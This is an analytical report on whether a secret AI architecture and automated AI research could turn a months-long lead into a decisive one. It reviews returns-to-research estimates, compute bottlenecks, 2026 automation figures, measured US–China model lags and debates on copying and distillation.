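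That number is a difference between two growth rates. It measures how much the gap grows each year, whatever its current size, so it belongs with φ. In the equation, however, λ<sub>x</sub> multiplies the gap. The two interpretations give the same result only when Δ*x* is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good.

Treating 0.5 as a fixed growth advantage and treating it as a coefficient on the gap can give very different results. If a leader starts 10% ahead and its technology grows faster by 0.5 a year, its technology is 1.8 times as good as the follower's after one year and about 160 times as good after ten. If 0.5 is instead a coefficient on the gap, the leader's technology is 1.17 times as good after one year and 1.4 million times as good after ten. The model that uses the coefficient therefore understates the early effect of automated research and greatly overstates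 the later one.

A proper value for λ<sub>x</sub> would come from the way progress responds to capability. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives it for small gaps. Ignoring delays,

growth rate of a small gap = *v* × (*g* − σ)

where *v* is the current pace of progress, *g* is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research, and σ is how much harder research becomes as capability advances. A gap feeds itself when *g*/σ is above 1. More chips or more researchers raise *v* and make everything happen faster, but in this basic model they don't change whether the gap grows or shrinks. In the growth equation from the start of the section, *g* − σ is simply *p* − 1.

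With software improving at 1.4 a year, a coefficient of 0.50 needs a *p* of about 1.36. That value isn't absurd, so the mistake doesn't show that the range is too high. At the pace of *AI 2027*, which Davidson put at a millionfold in six months, even a *p* of 1.1 gives a coefficient of 2.8. The follower's copying would have to be subtracted from either coefficient.

Delays then lower the coefficient again, often by a lot. Burtsev's equation includes the time an improvement takes to feed back into better research. At the *AI 2027* pace, with *g* at 1.1 and σ at 1, it gives a coefficient of about 0.8 if this takes a month and under 0.2 if it takes six months. The growth rate of the gap can't exceed the logarithm of *g*/σ, divided by the delay, however fast the research is. Forethought makes the same point in terms of generation time. A leader that can't shorten the cycle from one model to the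 next will struggle to turn fast research into a fast-growing lead.

These coefficients rise as progress accelerates and fall as good ideas run out, but Sytsma holds them constant for 20 years. He notes that if catch-up forces grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but stay finite, instead of widening forever.

The weak effect of late intervention is also partly a result of the simulations' assumptions. Full-stack denial lowers λ<sub>x</sub> by at most 0.06, so it can stop self-reinforcement only where λ<sub>x</sub> started below 0.06. A follower that stole the leader's model or bombed its data centres would change far more than that. The simulations also leave out alliances and third countries, and they measure income, so they don't show whether the richer side could defeat the poorer one or, as Davidson asks, out-produce the whole world.

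### When only the leader has the architecture

So far both companies have obeyed the same equations. A secret architecture could change the leader's equation and leave the follower's as it was.

Burtsev represents a research paradigm as having a limit *X*, with progress getting harder as capability *x* approaches it. In his basic version σ = *b*/(*X* − *x*), where *b* sets how quickly the difficulty rises. Dividing *g* by σ gives

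*g*/σ = *g* × (*X* − *x*)/*b*

As *x* nears the limit, *g*/σ falls below 1 and a period of self-reinforcing progress ends. But he allows a new architecture to raise the limit. Suppose both companies are at 0.5 on a scale where the limit is 1, and *g*/σ is 0.9, so small advantages fade. The leader's new architecture raises its own limit to 1.2, which increases its remaining room from 0.5 to 0.7 and *g*/σ to 1.26. The leader's improvements now build on themselves while the follower's still fade, and the clock-time lead can grow until the follower finds the architecture or something as good. The numbers are only illustrative, and nobody has measured *g* or σ for a real company, but the example shows how an architecture might be worth more than the compute it initially saves.

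With stronger feedback, a three-month lead also covers a larger share of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Burtsev ran scenarios that differ only in the strength of the feedback, with arbitrary thresholds for the two levels. With the strongest feedback, the step took 0.45 years, so a leader three months ahead would be more than halfway through it before the follower began. With the next strongest, it took 2.7 years, and three months would be about a tenth of it. With the weakest, it took 53 years.

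Secrecy has a drawback in the same framework, because companies that share their results can accelerate together when none of them could alone. Suppose three followers each have an internal *g*/σ of 0.6 and gain another 0.25 from the work of each of the other two. Each then has a total of 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1. Burtsev compares a world of closed laboratories with an open one, where strong sharing links three companies that are individually below 1. The open companies put in 20% less effort and have a slower development cycle, but they go from human-level AI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 years for the closed laboratories.

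He ran these as separate worlds with invented parameters, so they don't show that an open group would beat a closed leader. If the two competed, the leader could also read whatever the group published. The group would gain on the leader only if its members shared results with one another but not with the leader, or if the leader had too few researchers and chips to use everything it read.

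## Whether research can accelerate without more computers

The company with the secret architecture owns no more chips than its rival, and it can't build many data centres in six months. For its lead to grow enormously in that time, AI systems will have to keep improving software on roughly the chips it already has.

Suppose the company runs thousands of copies of its best model as researchers. They find a way to halve the computation the model needs, so the same chips can run twice as many copies, and the larger workforce looks for the next saving. But nobody can make the same discovery twice, and people tend to take the easy gains first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, lists two gains that developers have already made: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's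 size and the amount of data it learns from. Each further saving takes more work than the last, so progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the work each saving requires.

### Returns to research

Researchers compare these two growth rates with a number called the returns to research, or *r*. As Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2<sup>*r*</sup>.

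Suppose the field has put 1,000 researcher-years into its software, and AI systems now do all the research. The next 1,000 researcher-years will double the total, and doubling it again will take 2,000 more.

- If *r* is 1, the first doubling of effort doubles efficiency. The same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who finish twice the work in the same time, so progress continues at a steady rate.
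- If *r* is 2, efficiency quadruples. Four times as many researchers finish twice the work in half the time, and progress accelerates.
- If *r* is ½, efficiency rises only 1.4-fold. The next doubling of effort takes 1.4 times as long, and progress fades.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the outcomes on either side of 1 "foom" and "fizzle", terms it takes from the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

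In this simple model, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>1/*r* − 1</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes three months and efficiency doubles ten times, to about 1,000 times its starting level.

| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 128 years | 256 years |
| 0.83 | 11 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 3 months | 30 months |
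| 1.07 | 2 months | 25 months |
| 1.2 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 4 days | 10 months |
| 4 | under a day | 7 months |

Only an *r* above 1 counts as an explosion, but a thousandfold improvement takes only about five months less with an *r* of 1.07 than with an *r* of 1. For a company with a six-month lead, the length of the first doubling may matter more than whether *r* is above 1. The shortest times in the table are unrealistic, because nobody can design, train and test a new system in a day.

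Under this model, the exponent *p* in the previous section's growth equation equals 2 − 1/*r*. An *r* of 2 gives a *p* of 1.5, and even an *r* of 4 gives only 1.75. The examples in that section with *p* = 2 therefore assume stronger feedback than any *r* in the table produces.

The size of the burst also depends on how much more efficient software can get before reaching a limit. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, had little evidence about this limit. They based their estimate partly on interviews with people who guessed how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain, then asked others to review the results. In a comment on the work, one author accepted as fair the criticism that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on very dramatic explosions.

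### Estimates of *r*

Nobody has yet observed AI systems doing all of AI research, so estimates of *r* come from the years when humans did it. Researchers usually divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's main estimate, the efficiency of running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year (0.92 on a natural-log scale), and the number of researchers grows about 2.4-fold (0.86). Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an *r* of 1.07.

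He compares this with earlier estimates. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson divided the rates of progress in different domains of AI software by the growth of research inputs, and got values of *r* from 1 to 4. They assumed that AI systems had fully automated AI research, and asked whether progress would then accelerate. Erdil and colleagues had studied computer chess a year earlier and found an *r* slightly below 1.

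| Estimate | Domain | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | several domains | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

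Most of the central values of *r* are above 1, but most of the ranges extend both above and below 1. Much of this uncertainty comes from widely differing estimates of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows 6-fold a year, as in the main estimate of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the same growth in researchers gives an *r* of 2.1. MIRI's overall figure of 20-fold gives 3.5. If we count only the inventions that help equally at every scale, which improved efficiency by about 9% a year, *r* is roughly 0.1.

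The estimate of *r* also depends on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli counts only people, but AI companies were also buying far more chips for their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, counts both and assumes that the combined effort roughly tripled each year. Dividing Tadepalli's efficiency growth by that rate gives an *r* of 0.84. Counting only people may therefore credit them with progress that required the additional chips.

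### Quantity is not enough

Calculations with a single *r* treat researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

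In his model, a software intelligence explosion requires both the share of research tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them to improve fast enough. If AI did 90% of the tasks with almost no compute, human researchers would still have to do the other 10%, and their pace would limit the research as a whole. If AI could do nearly every task but never became more efficient, the company would have to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its research would soon stop speeding up.

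Tadepalli estimates capability from the length of the tasks that AI can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and reports the length at which the AI succeeds half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from METR's set of tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that until then only humans could do. He attributes 46% of the increase in length to better software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would stop if the number of chips stayed fixed.

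Tadepalli's main estimate for capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, while his estimate for efficiency is 1.07, just above it. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulated cases. He does not treat this share as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the cases. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

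The secret architecture adds AI researchers only if it reduces the computation needed to run them. An architecture that cuts the computation for training tenfold but leaves the computation for running unchanged helps the loop only if the company uses the saving to train a better model, which then does more or better work with the same computation.

Tadepalli's model leaves out two things that could make acceleration stronger: full automation of research, and AI that is better than the best human researchers at judging which directions to pursue. It also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could make acceleration much weaker.

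### A million researchers waiting for the same machines

An AI researcher can propose a new architecture in minutes, but testing it requires training a model. If a company has a million automated researchers and enough chips for a thousand experiments at a time, doubling the number of researchers may only lengthen the queue. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments, and only 10% to the final training runs of released models.

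Researchers who expect rapid acceleration reply that better researchers need fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe how extra thinking could replace some computing. Researchers could design experiments more carefully, choose more promising ones, and learn more from small tests before running large ones. Sceptics answer that the ideas still need a large test at some point.

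Economists describe this disagreement with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose the price of chips halves relative to researchers' wages. The elasticity is 1 if a company responds by using twice as many chips per researcher, 2 if it uses four times as many, and 0 if it uses the same number because each researcher needs a fixed number of chips.

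The standard formula for combining compute *K* and labour *L*, here with equal weights, is

research = (½*K*<sup>ρ</sup> + ½*L*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/elasticity

The table uses this formula to show how much faster research becomes when labour grows and the compute for experiments stays the same.

| Elasticity | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
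| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times | 14 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2.58 | 35 times | about 320,000 times |

If the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor is below 1, research speed has a ceiling when computing power is fixed, however many AI researchers the company runs. Whitfill and Wu show that progress can still accelerate without end in this case, but only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans would also have achieved endless acceleration. They consider that condition fairly implausible.

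Even with a ceiling, research could speed up a lot temporarily. It could become up to 16 times faster if the elasticity is 0.8, which might be enough to matter to a leader for six months, but at most twice as fast if the elasticity is 0.5.

#### One data set and two opposite answers

To estimate the elasticity, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies responded as chips became cheaper relative to staff. They collected 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. They took staff numbers from a business database and wages from financial statements, job advertisements and similar sources. They measured the price of compute by the cost of renting the chips each company probably had at the time.

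In the baseline version, companies combine researchers with raw computing power. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies used so much more of it per employee that wages became a smaller share of their costs. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so AI researchers could largely make up for a lack of chips.

The alternative version counts experiments close to the size of the company's best models. These models grew so fast that such an experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies still spent more on experiments relative to wages, which suggests that they could not replace experiments with researchers. The estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so more researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments.

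The estimate of zero is less reliable than it looks because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute. They took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. The number of frontier experiments a company can run therefore never changes in their data, so the estimate can't reflect any decision to run more or fewer. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figure also suggests a very different ratio for OpenAI in 2024, with nine times as much compute used for experiments as for final training runs, although the two sources may be counting different things.

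The estimate of 2.58 is also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but when compute prices are calculated differently, the elasticity falls below 1, to 0.89, although the margin of error includes 1. All the data also come from companies run by humans, and they include no case where the number of researchers rose a thousandfold without a similar rise in the number of machines.

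Both researchers also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive and proposes better tests. An AI company could randomly give its teams different amounts of staff and compute or, to save money, different amounts of AI labour. A cheaper test would be to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

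#### Bursts that stall

Even without a shortage of machines, AI may speed up only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system with two processes that each use half the resources. If AI improves only one of them, the system's efficiency can at most double, even if that process comes to need no resources at all. Some processes also have natural limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which acceleration reinforces itself for a while and then stalls.

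They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making an existing model faster to run, and less with architectures, where checking takes more. The company's AI researchers might therefore quickly reduce the cost of running the secret architecture but still be slow to find its successor. Some architectures also need large training runs before they show any advantage. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outpace the available training compute, so research could produce designs that nobody has enough chips to use.

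### How strong the loop was in 2026

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated whether the loop could sustain acceleration. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. They assumed returns to research of 1, and used the historical relationship between compute and the index to estimate how much the score rises when algorithms improve. On these assumptions, acceleration sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

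Cunningham and colleagues then estimated the actual gain per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is a gain of about 9% a point, compounded. To reach 15% a point, the increase would have had to be more than ninefold. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but appear to be getting stronger.

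This conclusion depends on their assumption that algorithms become 3 times more efficient each year. If the true rate is 6 times, the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. At 10 times, another estimate they list, the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated gain, and the loop would already be strong enough. But they think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points is only about 4% a point, which is below all three thresholds.

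Anthropic has also tried to measure automation task by task. According to Tadepalli, it divided its research and development on models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated each one. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the share of this work that Claude "leads", under human supervision, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. It used its own models for the ratings, and has not published the list of tasks or the individual scores.

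Even after a jump like this, the remaining 74% of research tasks would limit the total acceleration. Suppose AI could do 26% of research tasks alone, in unlimited quantity and at no cost, but gave no help with the rest. Under Tadepalli's main assumption about how much research tasks depend on one another, total research would be at most 2.2 times as fast. The limit rises to about 6 times when AI can do half of the tasks and to more than 350 times when it can do 90%. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, so a company that automated the last tasks a few months before its rivals could gain much more from that lead than from the same lead today. These limits don't include delays from the queue for experiments.

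Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI use is growing. Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for models from 2025. But lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries, and the comparison covers only one part of a researcher's job.

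OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds them very useful, but the chips that run them aren't available for experiments. The growth also means that research inputs may now be increasing much faster than the threefold rate behind the 15% threshold. If algorithmic progress hasn't sped up to match, the returns to research are lower than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and the loop is weaker.

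### Who gains when chips are scarce

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or company. They expect a "full-stack" explosion, which also needs the industries that make chips, to spread power across many countries and industries. The software explosion fits the example of the secret architecture only if software can improve quickly on a modest number of machines.

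Even if AI researchers can replace experiments, more chips help a follower, because the researchers themselves run on chips. With equally good software, a company with ten times the chips can run ten times as many researchers. But a leader can make up for a tenfold shortage of chips by making its AI need a tenth as much computing power, and its further improvements may build on one another. If experiments are the limit instead, extra researchers won't make up for the shortage, and the company with the most chips does the most research.

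Kokotajlo thinks a lead of months could well become decisive, but he accepts that an advantage in chips can outweigh it. He dropped the first version of his Israel example because he expected the United States, with more than ten times the computing power, to catch up quickly.

His later guess that ten times the computing power makes AI research about three times faster gives a rough idea of what "quickly" means. Suppose the follower has ten times the leader's chips and an AI that is equally useful for research. If the leader keeps a steady pace, a follower that starts six months behind catches up in three months, because it does nine months' worth of the leader's research while the leader does three. With only twice the chips, it would need about 15 months. The follower's AI will be worse at first, so these times are too short unless research is limited by experiments rather than by the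 quality of the researchers.

The secret architecture can make up for a shortage of chips for a while. If training takes a tenth of the computation, a company with a tenth of its rival's chips can run as many experiments on models of a given quality. But it can use that saving only once. If it trains a much more capable model instead, experiments close to the size of that model take as much computation as its experiments did before. When the rival copies the architecture, it gets the same saving and still has ten times the chips.

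So the company has to turn its advantage into more machines before that happens. It could do so through a loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which better AI brings in more money, the money buys more compute, and the compute makes the AI better. They also note that AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment, so the company might not have to wait for sales. But it would have to convince investors of the architecture's value without revealing how it works.

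The supply of chips is growing quickly, which makes it easier for a company to increase its share of computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 1.8-fold in six months. A company that starts with 5% and buys a quarter of all new capacity for six months would end up with about 14%. That is still a small share, and the company could reach it only if rivals hadn't already ordered the chips and data centres were ready for them. Local opposition alone led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

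## How fast rivals catch up

In the example, the rival needs six months to find something as good as the secret architecture. A lag of that length has been ordinary in the last few years. One of the main disagreements between the two sides is whether lags would stay that short once AI systems do the research.

### Measured lags

OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index for 352 days from March 2023, and no later model has led for nearly as long. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, from The Decoder, counts 17 changes at the top since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

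The seven-week figure understates how long a company stays ahead, because Epoch AI counts a change even when a company overtakes its own model, and it counts any rise in the score, even one within the margin of error. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 for another 98, so the company held first place for more than six months. According to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, the record has passed from one company to another only 12 times, or about once a quarter.

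Other measurements track open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so the gap between open and closed models is close to the gap between the two countries. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The lag depends on what counts as catching up. It averaged four months by this test, and six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one. The same scores also give a lag of about seven months, because the open model trailed by an average of 8 points and Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by about 14 points a year.

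The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), one of two government bodies that run their own tests, gives models 70 short hacking tasks and simulated company networks to break into step by step. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that open-weight models lagged the frontier by less than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured through most of 2025. AISI warns that this result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

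The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models on several subjects and keeps some of the tests private so that developers can't train for them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how much private tests matter. The Chinese developer Z.ai had rated its model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 passed 42% of the hidden checks and GPT-5.5 passed 78%, although the two models scored almost the same on public sets of competition mathematics.

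The newest estimate is from November 2026. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, cites an Epoch AI report that put Z.ai's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The article suggests that the gap could grow to nine months.

| Follower | Source | Lag behind the leading closed or American models |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
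| Open models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | CAISI | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, all subjects | CAISI | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, short hacking tasks | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, network attacks | AISI | just under 7 months |
| GLM 5.3, autumn 2026 | Epoch AI, cited by Tom's Hardware | 6 to 7 months |

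These lags are short compared with those in older industries. The economist Edwin Mansfield's 1985 paper *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* surveyed 100 American firms and found that rivals typically knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the finished product or process worked within about a year. AI developers have been matching each other's results in less time than those rivals took to get the information, before they had built anything with it.

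Mansfield found that new processes leaked more slowly than new products, because a firm can keep a process in-house. A secret architecture is closer to a process. One of the main ways information leaked was through staff who changed employers, but few now seem to move between the United States and China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research on 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom still did in 2025. Staff presumably move much more often between two companies in the same city.

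#### Five weeks or many months

Observers have judged Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, very differently. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that it had "all but erased" the American lead. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in a general ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis and trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap no longer held. According to scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 had come out 37 days before K3, which puts the lag on that ranking at about five weeks.

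The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on hacking and found a much wider gap (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated network attack with 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, so it was capable of it but unreliable. In a test with 41 known browser flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

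Percentages are even harder to interpret. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reported Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models were only 3% behind, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% is the gap between scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one set of tests, LiveBench. Scores bunch together as models approach the top of a test, so a 3% gap could mean a lag of a few weeks or most of a year. In November, Tom's Hardware found the best Chinese model at 47 and the best American one at 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which had changed its methods in the meantime.

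Private tests and long tasks seem the better guide to a lead that might become decisive, because an automated researcher has to work reliably on problems that nobody has published. On these measures, rivals mostly lag by six to eight months.

### From o1 to R1 in four months

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models mostly answered straight away, but OpenAI had trained this one to reason at length first. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. DeepSeek offered a preview of a similar model, R1, in November, ten weeks later. It released R1 itself on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview.

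OpenAI announced that the method was large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own written reasoning. The announcement included a few complete samples of the reasoning and a graph showing that accuracy in a mathematics contest rose steadily with more training and also rose when the model had longer to think. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm, the training problems, its grading method or the model's size, and customers saw only summaries of the reasoning.

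DeepSeek therefore had to find a training method that worked, and its report on R1 describes a surprisingly simple one. The model wrote a group of answers to each mathematics or programming problem, a program checked them against fixed rules, and training favoured the answers that scored above the group's average. This alone raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek then added some worked examples, mainly to make the reasoning readable, and further rounds of training. The report also lists two failed approaches that OpenAI's announcement had not ruled out. One used a second model to grade each step of the reasoning, and the other searched through partial solutions much as AlphaGo searches through moves.

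Knowing that a method works shortens the search because it changes how a laboratory interprets its own failures. Suppose that before o1 a laboratory thought there was a 10% chance that reinforcement learwould produce strong reasoning, and that even if the idea was sound, each attempt had a 50% chance of failing through some mistake. After two failed attempts, the laboratory should put the chance that the idea is sound at under 3%, and it would probably give up. Once a rival has shown that the idea is sound, the same two failures mean only that the laboratory hasn't found the right version yet. From a graph like OpenAI's, the laboratory can also get an idea of how much computing power to commit and how much improvement to expect from it.

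Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), is only partly right to think that the graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce, and to describe R1 as a copy of American training techniques with improvements. DeepSeek had published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, and by December it had a strong base model to apply it to. A developer without that algorithm and base model would have needed longer than the 130 days DeepSeek took.

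The lag also depends on the benchmark used. In January, R1 roughly matched the full version of o1 on mathematics contests. On Epoch's broader index, o1 scores 142.7, and DeepSeek's revised R1 of May 2025 scores 142.2. By that measure, DeepSeek may have needed until late May to match a model that OpenAI had released in December.

A secret architecture would give rivals fewer clues than o1 did. Samples of o1's reasoning showed what its training had achieved, but text from a model with a new architecture looks like text from any other model. If the company announced a tenfold saving, however, or cut its prices enough for rivals to guess at one, they would learn that searching for a better architecture was worth the expense.

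### Training on a rival's answers

A rival can also distil the leader's finished model by training on its answers and, preferably, its written reasoning. The rival's model might then match much of what the leader's can do. But distillation doesn't reveal how the leader produced those abilities, so the rival's own training runs would still cost ten times as much as the leader's.

Tom's Hardware reports that many people believe Chinese developers owe much of their recent progress to distillation, though several of the leading ones deny it. The Decoder suggested that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. The public versions of the best American models have safeguards against requests for help with cyberattacks, so a developer training on their answers would get few examples of such help. But Moonshot could just as well have trained K3 less on these tasks, and outsiders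 can't easily tell which explanation is right.

American developers made distillation harder in the autumn of 2026. In October Anthropic described stronger defences against it. Several companies also hide their models' raw reasoning, and The Information reported that this was now a problem for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware estimated that the gap could grow to nine months, assuming such obstacles work. At about the same time, the US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it was short of chips. If the gap does widen, either change could be the cause, so it will be hard to tell how much distillation matters.

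### Whether copying would speed up too

Kokotajlo had argued that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, and he later extended the point to ordinary imitation. A rival's engineers have to notice a new product, take it apart, work out how the leader made it and set up production of their own. If this takes a year and the leader's research runs 100 times faster than normal, the leader will have made a century of ordinary progress by the time the copy is ready.

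Kokotajlo also expects leaks and spying to decline, because hardly any humans will know the important secrets once AI systems do the research. A human spy can't take a job among AI systems in a data centre, and he thinks it will be easier to stop those systems from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He is fairly confident that a leader further into an intelligence explosion would also be much harder to hack.

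Davidson thinks the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world is that other countries could copy its technology. This is also the point on which he is most uncertain. In the twentieth century, copying existing technologies let Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States. To prevent copying, a leader would have to stop spies and hackers, control what its companies published, and keep engineers from taking apart any of the robots and phones it sold. Davidson doubts that spying accounts for much of the spread of technology, and thinks that publishing and selling OpenAI's o1 model mattered more.

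Trade would make secrecy harder still. An AI that can design robots is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the leading country. Davidson imagines American AI systems teaching German workers to build new kinds of robot in their existing factories. American companies would compete for that business. If their government banned it, they would lose a lot of income, and Chinese companies might take their customers. He concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. A small group that had seized power might make that effort, or an American-led bloc might do so by extending today's export controls to advanced AI.

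Kokotajlo agrees that the leader would sell abroad, but he expects it to keep its best systems and sell the second-best. He isn't reassured by the fact that the factories would be on German soil, since European colonisers also built many factories and railways on other people's land.

Davidson asked why AI should help inventors more than imitators, when imitators start with clues. Kokotajlo then realised that he had been picturing unassisted humans trying to copy the work of superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed very capable AI on both sides. Kokotajlo accepted that copying might become almost 100 times faster if other countries had equally good AI. Davidson accepted that in an explosion as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a follower using AI six months out of date might well copy too slowly to catch up.

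The disagreement then comes down to two ratios. Suppose copying a discovery takes a fraction *c* of the work that went into making it. The follower keeps pace if

follower's speed / leader's speed > *c*

For example, if a discovery would take human researchers ten years, a leader working at 100 times human speed makes it in about five weeks. If *c* is 0.3, the follower has three years' worth of human work to do.

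| Follower's speed, relative to humans | Time to copy | Leader's progress meanwhile, in ordinary years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no AI) | 3 years | 300 |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 30 |
| 30 times | 5 weeks | 10 |
| 100 times | 11 days | 3 |

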